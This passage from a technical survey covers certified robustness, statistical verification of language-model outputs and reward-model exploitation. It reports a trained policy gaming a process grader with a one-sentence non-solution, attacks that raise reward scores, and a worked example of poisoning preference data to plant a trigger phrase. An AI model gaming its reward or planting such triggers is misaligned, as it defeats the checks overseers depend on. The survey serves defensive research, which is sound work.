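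An oracle can also accept something only because it is incomplete. In the secure-code part of the reasoning experiment, some chains contained draft code that the oracle accepted. BEAVER proved the final answer risky after 22% of these chains for one model and 49% for the other. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft had passed only because it stopped before the insecure line, so the risky answer was not evidence that the model had changed its approach.

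### One prompt and one decoding rule

A verdict about one prompt does not extend to a rewording of it. It also depends on the decoding rule, which determines how the model picks tokens from its probabilities. The main experiments used the model's unmodified probabilities, at a temperature of 1. Wadhwa and colleagues repeated them with other rules for the same four-billion-parameter model (risky / safe / undecided, out of 300):

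| Decoding rule | Secure code | Toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 1 | 103 / 53 / 144 | 52 / 144 / 104 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 98 / 148 / 54 | 44 / 203 / 53 |
| Temperature 0.7, likeliest tokens only | 102 / 189 / 9 | 45 / 234 / 21 |
| Always the likeliest token | 85 / 215 / 0 | 31 / 269 / 0 |

Rules that concentrate probability on fewer responses make verification easier, and a developer who will deploy a model with one of these rules can verify it directly under that rule. The last rule needs no verifier, because it allows only one response to each prompt, and a single run reveals it. But that response can be a poor guide to those the model could give under other rules. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) studied four models that refused all 100 harmful requests under the last rule, and found that they still assigned between 0.4% and 21% of their probability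 to harmful responses.

Two runs of BEAVER with the same prompts and decoding rule gave different verdicts on 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts, because the software that runs the model returned slightly different probabilities each time. BEAVER's bounds are therefore certain only for the probabilities it received in a given run. BEAVER also needs those probabilities to work, so the developer or anyone with the model's weights can use it, but a customer who sees only the response text cannot.

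## When a low failure rate protects against an attacker

An attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them at random. If a network misclassifies one changed image in a billion, random changes will almost never cause an error, but an attacker who finds that image can use it every time. Security therefore seems to depend on the smallest change that fools the network, not on how many changes do. In 2020, Baluta and colleagues raised this objection to their own measure, adversarial density, and gave two replies.

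Their first reply is that some defences take a vote over many noisy copies of an input, and the density of adversarial inputs decides the vote. They illustrate this with two networks, and we can add numbers to the example. Suppose inputs are points in a plane and the attacker can move a point anywhere within a disc of radius r. Network A is right up to a distance of 0.6r and wrong beyond that, so it is wrong on 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of the disc. Network B is wrong from 0.2r outwards, but only in a tenth of all directions, so it is wrong on 0.1 × (1 − 0.2²), or 9.6%. The nearest adversarial input is three times as far away for A, but if a defence takes a majority vote over points drawn uniformly from the disc, A gives the wrong label and B the right one.

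This shows that density is the right basis for choosing a network to put inside such a defence. Density doesn't help someone who deploys the network by itself, because an attacker limited to changes of 0.5r would then beat B but not A.

The second reply is that the smallest successful change is very hard to find. Attacks give only an upper limit on its size, which falls whenever someone invents a better attack. Yes/no verifiers time out on large networks. Density is much easier to measure, but that doesn't make it a substitute for the size of the smallest successful change.

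### A flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Suppose the changed images fill a ball of radius r around this point, and the network's decision boundary is a flat surface 0.1r from the point. The network mislabels every image beyond the surface.

To find the density, we need to know how far a random point in the ball lies in the direction of the boundary. In n dimensions, the squared distance of a random point from the centre averages r²n/(n + 2). By symmetry, each direction contributes an equal part, r²/(n + 2). The position along any one direction therefore has a standard deviation of r/√(n + 2), and for large n it is very nearly normally distributed. For n = 3,072:

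- standard deviation = r/√3,074 = 0.018r
- distance to the boundary = 0.1r/0.018r = 5.54 standard deviations
- density ≈ 1 − Φ(5.54) = 1.5 × 10⁻⁸

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The density is about 1.5 in 100 million (1.4 without the approximation). In three dimensions, the same boundary would cut off 43% of the ball.

This network would almost certainly pass a threshold test with a limit of 0.001. Random testing would need around 70 million draws to find one adversarial image, while an attacker who can find the direction to the boundary has to move only a tenth of the way to the edge of the ball. The density of adversarial images falls to 0.001 once the boundary is 0.056r away, or 0.008r for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

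(For a flat boundary, adversarial hardness is also proportional to the distance of the nearest adversarial input, which may be why it correlated so well with attacks. In 3,072 dimensions it would be about 18 times that distance.)

Real decision boundaries can be nearly flat. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in an image. If the model mislabels a fraction μ of the noisy images and the boundary is flat, the nearest error is −σΦ⁻¹(μ) away from the original, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, that distance is 0.23, while a typical noisy image is 5.54 away. For most of the test images they tried, the nearest error an attack could find was about as far away as this formula predicts.

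One of their examples also shows that a single failure rate can mislead. A network labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula gives a distance of 0.246 from the photograph to the nearest "poodle", and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label, not just "poodle", found an error at 0.024.

A high failure rate proves that errors are close. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share μ of noisy images fails (with μ below one half), then at least half of noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a failure, whatever the shape of the boundary. A flat boundary is the best case because it keeps failures as far away as this limit allows. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a similar limit for data on a sphere, again for any model. A low failure rate does not prove that errors are far away, because a thin spike of errors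 can reach almost to the original image and barely raise the failure rate.

Results of this kind led some researchers to argue that adversarial examples are inevitable. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises their argument that almost every input is close to an error if the inputs have many dimensions and their distribution is concentrated enough. Gaussian noise around one image is concentrated in this sense, but natural images may not be. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimated the concentration of several image benchmarks and found strong evidence that it is not the main cause of the networks' vulnerability. So robust image classifiers may be possible, but a low failure rate in noise doesn't show that a particular network is robust.

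### How averaging turns a failure rate into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing is a defence in which a low failure rate does limit an attacker. It replaces a network f with a smoothed classifier g, which adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. PixelDP, which Baluta and colleagues tested with PROVERO, was an early version. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee for randomized smoothing in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

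Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then no change to the input shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter g's answer. R is the certified radius. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For noise of σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, R = 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16.

To see why, suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance of 1. The cloud of noisy copies moves by the same distance, which is two standard deviations, so the old and new clouds overlap. We know only that f labels 99% of the old cloud correctly. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst f consistent with this has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. That f still labels Φ(2.326 − 1/0.5), or 63%, of the new cloud correctly. This is more than half, so g's answer doesn't change. The share falls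 to 50% when the attacker moves the input by 1.16.

The guarantee covers g, not the original network f. f may be wrong on an input 0.001 away, and an attacker who can feed that input directly to f will succeed. If the attacker feeds it to g instead, g adds fresh noise, so the bad input has almost no influence on the vote. With p = 1 − p_A, the two-class radius is −σΦ⁻¹(p), which is also Ford and colleagues' distance for a flat boundary. This formula gives the distance to the nearest error of f only if f's boundary is flat, but it gives a safe distance for g whatever the shape of f's boundary.

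g's owner doesn't know p_A exactly and has to estimate a lower bound from samples. If all n noisy copies get the same label, the bound is α^(1/n), where α is the allowed chance of error. This caps the radius at σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), even for a network whose label never changes under noise. The table uses α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit on p_A | Largest radius | Largest radius for σ = 0.5 |
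| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

By the end of the table, ten times as many copies add only about half a σ. More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images, using a smoothed classifier that was right on 67% of unchanged ones. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, and accuracy on unchanged images was 44%. A radius of 1 is enough to change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

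Even within the certified radius, an attacker can make a classifier that uses few samples abstain often by pushing the vote towards a tie, because it abstains when the vote is close.

### Certificates for language and vision-language models

Gaussian noise makes no sense for text, but one can replace tokens at random. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certified detectors that use language models to judge whether a request is harmful. The smoothed detector makes noisy copies of a request and flags the request if the share of copies judged harmful is above a threshold. The certified radius is the number of tokens an attacker can change without getting a harmful request past the detector.

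The calculation is simplest when the noise masks each token with probability β. If the attacker changes d tokens, a noisy copy masks all of them with probability βᵈ, and then looks the same as a copy made from the original request. Even if the attacker controls the verdict on every other copy, a detector that flags a share p_A of the original's copies will flag at least p_A − (1 − βᵈ) of the changed request's copies. For β = 0.1 and a detector that flags every copy of the original, this minimum is 10% after one change, 1% after two and 0.01% after four.

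A useful radius therefore requires a very low threshold. Chen and colleagues set theirs at 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, so one harmful verdict in about 22,000 copies is enough to flag a request. At that threshold, with random replacement instead of masking, a GPT-4o detector had an average certified radius of 2.02 changed tokens over 50 harmful requests. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 in a set of representative cases, the average radius fell to zero.

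A radius of 2.02 is close to the most one could ask for on these short requests, since by Chen and colleagues' own annotation, an average of 2.12 tokens can change before a request might stop being harmful. But real attacks use far more tokens; those in the same paper append 20. Using the detector would also take a lot of computation. Certification took a million noisy copies per request, and a request right at the threshold needs about 100,000 copies for a 99% chance of at least one harmful verdict. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts, but they note that those prompts don't provide an independent estimate of how often the detector would raise false alarms.

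An attacker can change either the image or the text given to a model that accepts both. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, kept the text fixed, added noise to the image and used a second model to classify the responses as harmful or harmless. The average radius with 100 noisy images was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 and half of the radius with 10,000. The caps in the table above have nearly the same ratios (61% and 47%). Answering with 100 noisy images took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors, compared with about 1.6 seconds for a normal response.

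They also prove that the radius remains valid when the second model makes mistakes, as long as it is wrong less than half the time. The proof assumes that the model is equally likely to mislabel harmful and harmless responses. Suppose instead that it passes 20% of harmful responses and never rejects a harmless one. If 60% of responses are harmless, it will count 68% as harmless, and the certified radius will be too large.

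*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies a safety filter against simultaneous changes to text and image. It uses memes whose text and image are each harmless alone but harmful together. Combining separate certificates for the text and the image is not enough, because an attacker can stay within both limits and still change the filter's decision. Among 100 examples where at least one method gave a certificate, the average image radius was 3.76 if the attacker also added one token, and the average text radius was 3.07 added tokens. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the average text radius fell to 0.33, so most of these memes had no guarantee against even one changed token.

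### Is a certified model secure?

The main argument in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) is that an input can have a certificate even if someone has already tampered with it. A certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different label, but does not show that the current label is right. A classifier that gives every input the same label with probability 0.75 would certify all of them, and most of its labels would be wrong.

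*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) separates three uses of the word "certification": training a network to have a low worst-case error, measuring the share of labelled test inputs on which the network is both correct and robust, and checking each input as it arrives. The constant classifier would do badly on the labelled test, so the argument applies mainly to checks on arriving inputs, whose true labels are unknown.

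A certificate proves something useful if the attacker can change an input only by a limited amount. Suppose an input arrives with a certified radius of 1.16, and the attacker can have moved it by at most 1. The original input is within that radius, so the classifier would have given it the same label. The label may be wrong, but the attack did not cause the error. Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates work against an attacker whose limit is known. The disagreement is about attackers who ignore the limit, against whom the certificate proves nothing.

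Their second argument is that certificates help attackers learn where not to search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. This is sensible, but the guarantee inside the radius holds even if the attacker has seen the certificate. Seeing it only lets the attacker search faster outside the radius.

A certificate also applies to only one measure of change. Randomized smoothing measures its radius as a straight-line distance, but an attacker might prefer to change every pixel slightly. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If they all change by the same amount, a radius of 1 covers the change only when that amount is less than 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is two-thirds of one of the 255 brightness steps. Rotating an image can also move it far outside the radius while leaving it easily recognisable.

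Mangal and colleagues reply that nobody can define "looks the same to a person" formally, and that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement. A network that fails on tiny changes will also fail against an attacker with more freedom. They see certification as a way out of the cycle in which new attacks break each new defence. Chen and colleagues' results show that this cycle continues. Their strongest attack left most of the deterministic defences they tried with close to 0% robustness.

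Last, Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other precautions, and that certificates will become "security theater". They support this mainly by comparison with differential privacy, where formal guarantees can turn into advertising. They reject the objection that some protection is better than none, because a false sense of security could do more harm than the certificate does good. They also answer the objection that certificates are still a tool for specialists, saying that others will eventually rely on them. The comparison with differential privacy doesn't settle whether users really do become careless, which is an empirical question. Stating clearly which changes a certificate covers would address much of the concern.

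### When the failure rate is the right measure

A failure rate is the right measure of risk in four situations.

- **Random faults.** Sensor noise and transmission errors don't search for weak points. The rate is then the risk itself, provided that the test noise matches the real noise.
- **Blind attackers.** Some attackers can't see the system or learn from its responses. The test must then use the inputs they would actually send. When Chen and colleagues optimised attacks against the language model Vicuna-7B without its defence, a filter for unnatural text kept the refusal rate at 98%. When they optimised the same attack against the model and filter together, the refusal rate was 0%.
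- **Limited tries.** If each try is an independent draw with failure probability p, then k tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is at most kp. With p = 0.001, 100 tries give a 9.5% chance of success and 1,000 give 63%. A limit on the number of tries helps much less if the attacker can work out a good input beforehand on a copy of the model.
- **A defence that averages.** With randomized smoothing, the failure rate in noise determines a certified radius. The attacker must be unable to bypass the averaging or make larger changes.

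In other situations, the analysis should bound the smallest change that succeeds, or the worst result an attacker can reach with the available changes. Optimisation against a reward model is one such situation, because it uses the score of each response to find responses that score higher.

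## How reward models are manipulated and what a certificate must cover

An attacker can manipulate a reward model by altering the responses it scores or by corrupting the preference data it learns from. Ordinary training against the reward model can do similar damage without an attacker, because it reinforces whatever scores well. As of December 2026, no published method appears to bound how often a reward model gives a high score to a response that a trusted judge would reject. Such a bound might not hold after training, which can make a one-in-a-million error appear in most responses.

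### Training and using a reward model

Developers collect preference data by showing people two responses to a prompt x and asking which is better. They then train a reward model R, which gives each response a single number, by minimising the preference loss. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write it as

L = −E[ln σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))]

Here y_w is the response that people preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The value of σ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person prefers y_w. If R scores y_w two points higher than y_l, that probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If R scores it two points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13.

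The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

There are two common ways to use the scores. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from a language model and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which is then called the policy, to maximise

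E[R(x, y)] − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the trained policy and π₀ the starting one. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the trained policy's responses, measured in nats. At 10 nats, a typical response is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely under the trained policy as under the starting one. The constant β sets how heavily training penalises this drift.

### Altered responses

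In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. Some changes were natural, such as paraphrases and typos. Others were deliberately misleading, such as a comment calling each line of a correct program bad. All ten leading reward models they tested became less accurate, and in many cases they did worse than random guessing. The natural changes also caused large drops in accuracy, though usually smaller than those from the misleading changes.

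RewardBench's maths questions can hide a reward model's reliance on formatting. In every pair, the correct response puts its answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so its preference depended on the format in at least 22% of pairs.

To reduce this sensitivity, Wu and colleagues added a training penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. On difficult conversations, the drop in accuracy caused by the changes shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points. However, more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the unaltered pairs, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the altered pairs rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. Tests that used the reward model to pick the best of 64 responses or to choose training examples provide better evidence. In these tests, a language-model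 judge preferred the results from the more robust reward model in up to 59% of cases.

*HARVE* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of responses in which one response exploits a known weakness. Eight open models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average. Results were much worse for some weaknesses. When the bad response had its expressions of uncertainty removed, one model scored the good response higher only 21.4% of the time. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of attack, so greater size did not guarantee better resistance.

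### Training against the score

Bukharin and colleagues built Adv-RM, which trains a language model to find mistakes in a target reward model. The language model gets a high reward for responses that the target scores above average but a second reward model scores very low. An attack succeeds if the target scores its response above an ordinary one but a judge prefers the ordinary one.

The table compares Adv-RM with over-training, which means continuing ordinary reinforcement learning for three times as long as gives the best results.

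| Reward model attacked | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Over-training, human judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Some successful responses only repeated the prompt, some had nonsense in the middle of a long text, and some lacked punctuation. People judged about 50 pairs for each method and reward model, so a result of 100% is compatible with a true success rate as low as 93%. The responses came from a model trained to attack, so these rates do not show how often an ordinary model would produce such responses.

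Adding about 1,000 of the successful attacks to the preference data, labelled as the worse responses, made the reward model more robust. After two rounds of this, Adv-RM no longer succeeded, and a policy trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. But Adv-RM searches for responses on which two reward models disagree, so it can miss errors that both models share, and its failure to find an attack doesn't show that none exists.

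In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) traced over-optimisation mainly to excessive variation in the size of the reward model's internal activations. They added to the training loss a penalty that keeps the scores in each batch centred on zero. Policies trained on the resulting reward models more closely matched the reference model used as a stand-in for human preferences.

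Ordinary training can exploit a reward model as thoroughly as a deliberate attack. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which grade each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward.

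With a grader from Skywork, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 out of 1, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 3–4%, or about one of the 30 AIME problems in a year. With a grader from Qwen, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to stop after one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. This got full marks because the grader checks for wrong steps, and a solution with no mathematics has none.

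The policy's score rose eightfold without a matching rise in accuracy, which is evidence that it was exploiting the Skywork grader. Low accuracy alone would not prove this, because the problems may have been too hard for such a small model. Tiwari and colleagues also reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems, keeping the mathematics the same. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy, so wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but this does not show that the reasoning improved, since accuracy on the training problems had barely moved.

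The Qwen grader had seemed robust in an earlier test, in which Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. For the Skywork grader with 1.5 billion parameters, the best string raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and it worked almost as well on problems from the following year. For the Qwen grader, every string they found lowered the average on the original problems from 0.66, and none raised the average on the following year's problems by more than 0.02, from 0.29 to 0.31. The Qwen grader's resistance to this search therefore did not predict what reinforcement learning would find.

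### Corrupted preference data

There is much less evidence about corrupted preference data. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports an incident in which corrupted labels led an automatic system to delete correct compliance rules from the prompt it was revising. The system was not training a reward model, but the preference loss used to train one has a similar weakness.

Suppose 100 pairs in a dataset of 100,000 contain a certain phrase in one of the two responses. An attacker supplies 90 of these pairs and always labels the response with the phrase as better. In the other ten, honest annotators prefer the response without it. If nothing else distinguishes the responses, the loss is lowest when σ of the score difference equals 0.9. The phrase then adds ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points, to a response's score, although the attacker controls only 0.09% of the data.

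The result is a trojan in the reward model, with the phrase as its trigger. If ordinary responses almost never contain the phrase, the reward model will look normal in tests. A policy trained on its scores would still gain 2.2 points whenever it used the phrase.

### The property to verify

Call a response an exploit if it satisfies the property

R(x, y) > T(x), and a trusted judge rejects y.

The violation probability p is the chance that a random prompt and a random response to it satisfy this property. The threshold T has to depend on the prompt, because scores for different prompts are not comparable. Bukharin and colleagues use the starting policy's average score on each prompt. A stricter threshold is the score that only the top 1% of that policy's responses reach.

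The judge, which serves as the oracle, can check the final answer to a maths problem or run tests on a program. For open-ended writing, the judge has to be a person or another model, and the choice can matter a great deal. In the Llama-Nemotron row of the table above, the success rate is 83% with human judges and 24% with Llama 405B as the judge.

The natural input distribution draws prompts from those the system will receive and responses from the starting policy. A threshold test can then bound p. If three million responses contain no exploit, then by the zero-failure rule p is at most one in a million, with 95% confidence. Only responses that score above T need a judge, so setting T at the top 1% leaves about 30,000 to check. This is still a lot of work for people, and a model acting as judge would raise far more false alarms than there are real exploits.

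BEAVER could compute guaranteed bounds for one prompt and short responses, given an automatic judge, but it could not reject a response before it is complete, because a reward model's score depends on the whole response. Splitting and importance sampling could estimate p without a guarantee. Counting methods and methods that divide the input space cannot yet handle networks close to this size. Randomized smoothing could limit how much a smoothed score changes when an attacker replaces a few tokens, which would help against altered responses but not against entirely new ones.

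No one appears to have applied any of these methods to this property. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) called the effect of such training on worst-case behaviour unclear and suggested studying it with theory and rigorous evaluations. The nearest certificate, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), covers changes to the reward model's weights, not the frequency of exploits.

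### Picking the best of n responses

Suppose a test has shown that exploits have probability p = 0.000001 under the starting policy. Best-of-n sampling can return an exploit only if at least one of the n responses is an exploit. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

For n = 1,000, the chance of returning an exploit is at most 0.1%, and it is close to 0.1% if exploits always get the highest score. A service that answered a million prompts this way could return about 1,000 exploits, compared with one without selection.

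*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* includes a small example that shows how quality can rise and then fall as n grows. A model has five possible responses:

| Response | Probability | Score | True quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The scores are nearly right for the three common responses and badly wrong for the two rare ones. Applying best-of-n gives the following averages:

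| n | Chance of returning e | Average score | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Quality peaks at n = 8, where the model usually returns c. For larger n, it increasingly returns d or e instead. The score keeps rising as n grows, so it can't be used to detect the decline in quality. Neither can the win rate, which is how often the selected response scores at least as high as an ordinary one. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that the win rate can reach n/(n + 1), or 99.9% for n = 1,000, while true quality falls.

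Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off in general. Their upper bound on the shortfall in quality has two terms. One shrinks roughly as 1/n, because more samples are more likely to include a good response. The other is √(n × e²), where e² is the reward model's average squared error under the starting policy, and it grows because more samples also reach rare responses that the reward model misjudges. They prove that this second loss does occur in some cases. In their experiments on school maths problems, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tunes the strength of selection to stop where true quality begins to fall.

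### Training to a KL limit

Reinforcement learning can make exploits far more common than best-of-n can. Let q be the probability of an exploit under the trained policy. Sorting responses into "exploit" and "not an exploit" discards information, and discarding information can't increase a KL divergence. Therefore

KL ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The right-hand side equals q ln(1/p) + (1 − q) ln(1/(1 − p)) − h(q), where h(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). The middle term is never negative and h(q) is at most ln 2, so

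q ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/p)

For a KL divergence of 10 nats and p = 0.000001, this gives (10 + 0.693)/13.816, or 77%. Solving the first inequality exactly gives 76%. No general bound based on KL alone can be tighter, because some policy reaches this limit. It raises the total probability of exploits to 76% and leaves the relative probabilities among exploits, and among other responses, unchanged.

| KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible q, exact | Largest possible q, simple form |
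| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 12.3% |
| 5.9 | 48% | 48% |
| 10 | 76% | 77% |

The limit reaches 100% at 13.8 nats, which is ln(1/p). The bound in *Optimizing the Score* is looser. For this property, it allows q to exceed p by up to √(KL/2), which is 71% at 1 nat and passes 100% at 2 nats.

The usual training objective can produce such a policy. Its exact optimum multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(R/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose exploits score 1.5 points higher than all other responses, which have equal scores. With β = 0.15, the optimal policy produces exploits 2% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so 77% of the time. A modest change in one training setting therefore separates a rare problem from a dominant one. (Real training may stop well short of the optimum, or never come across the exploit.)

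The 5.9-nat row shows why KL is a poor way to carry a certificate over to a new policy. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. That bound alone cannot rule out exploits in 48% of responses, but best-of-n produces them in at most 0.1%. The figures differ because KL limits only an average, so a policy can stay within the limit while making one kind of response far more than n times as likely, which best-of-n never does.

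To keep q below 1% under a KL limit of 10 nats, p would have to be below about 10⁻⁴³⁷. No sampling test could establish that, but some exploits are that improbable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for high-scoring token strings. The best one had a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ under the starting model, so a policy limited to 10 nats could produce it at most 0.75% of the time. A KL limit thus gives good protection against one particular string of gibberish but little against fluent exploits, such as a short and empty answer, which the starting policy might already produce occasionally.

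KL also limits how far the average score can rise, provided that extreme scores are rare enough. For scores whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_R, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a maximum gain of σ_R√(2 × KL), or about 4.5 standard deviations at 10 nats. This bound applies to the score gain whether it comes from good responses or from exploits.

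With heavier tails, even that limit disappears. If the chance of a score above z is 1/z², scores above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to one in 10,000 adds at least 100 points to the average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.002 nats. If the extreme scores are errors, the average rises without any improvement in the policy. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

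Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they examined. The more realistic of their tests used 16,000 responses from a language model, which is too few to reveal errors much rarer than one in 5,000. They warn that future reward models could have heavier tails.

### Limits that preserve a certificate

A certificate for the starting policy carries over if no response becomes more than W times as likely, because then q ≤ Wp. Best-of-n meets this condition with W = n. A weaker condition limits the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the trained policy's responses. If that average is C, then

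q ≤ √(C × p)

If p = 0.000001, C must be at most 100 to keep q at or below 1%. Huang and colleagues use an inequality of this kind to carry a small average error over to a new policy.

They also propose a selection rule that penalises C instead of KL. It multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, and gives responses below the cut-off zero probability. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the penalty's strength is 0.1, the ideal version of this rule makes no response more than 11 times as likely as it was at the start. An exploit with p = 0.000001 would then have at most an 11-in-a-million chance of being selected, however many samples the rule draws. In practice the rule estimates the cut-off from samples, so the limit holds only approximately. In their experiments, the rule's accuracy stayed roughly level as the number of samples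 grew, while best-of-n's accuracy declined.

Reinforcement learning normally penalises KL divergence but sets no limit on W or C. A more robust reward model may reduce the drift. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained on adversarially trained reward models tended to have a lower KL divergence per token, and language-model judges preferred their responses. But less drift gives a useful bound only if p was already small enough.

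Testing the trained policy directly is usually easier. If 3,000 of its responses contain no exploit, then q is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, whatever the KL divergence. This bound holds only for that version of the policy, so further training requires a new test. A developer who tests 20 versions and releases one that passes needs about 6,000 clean responses per version for the same confidence, because each test is another chance for a bad version to pass by luck.

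The judge also has to stay out of training. If its verdicts guide what to train next, the policy can exploit the judge's mistakes too. *Optimizing the Score* notes that fresh prompts do not solve this, because a judge with a systematic bias will apply it to them as well. A second judge could expose that bias, but only if it does not have the same one.

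## A certified radius for reward-based training updates

In 2026, Ono and colleagues introduced SignCert-PO (Sign-Certified Policy Optimization), which certifies the direction of a training update instead of the score behind it. For each response, it computes a certified radius, the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would make training push the response's probability the other way. Responses with a small radius count for less in training. SignCert-PO beat the alternatives in most tests. However, the certificate does not rule out reward hacking, because an exploit can have a large radius.

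### Why the sign matters

SignCert-PO modifies Dr.GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their scores. A response's advantage A is its score minus the group's average score. If four responses score 2, 0, 1.2 and 0.8, the average is 1 and the advantages are 1, −1, 0.2 and −0.2.

Each response then contributes A × ∇ ln π(y|x) to the update, where the gradient ∇ ln π(y|x) is the direction that raises its log-probability fastest. Taken alone, a step of size η changes that log-probability by about

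η × A × ‖∇ ln π(y|x)‖²

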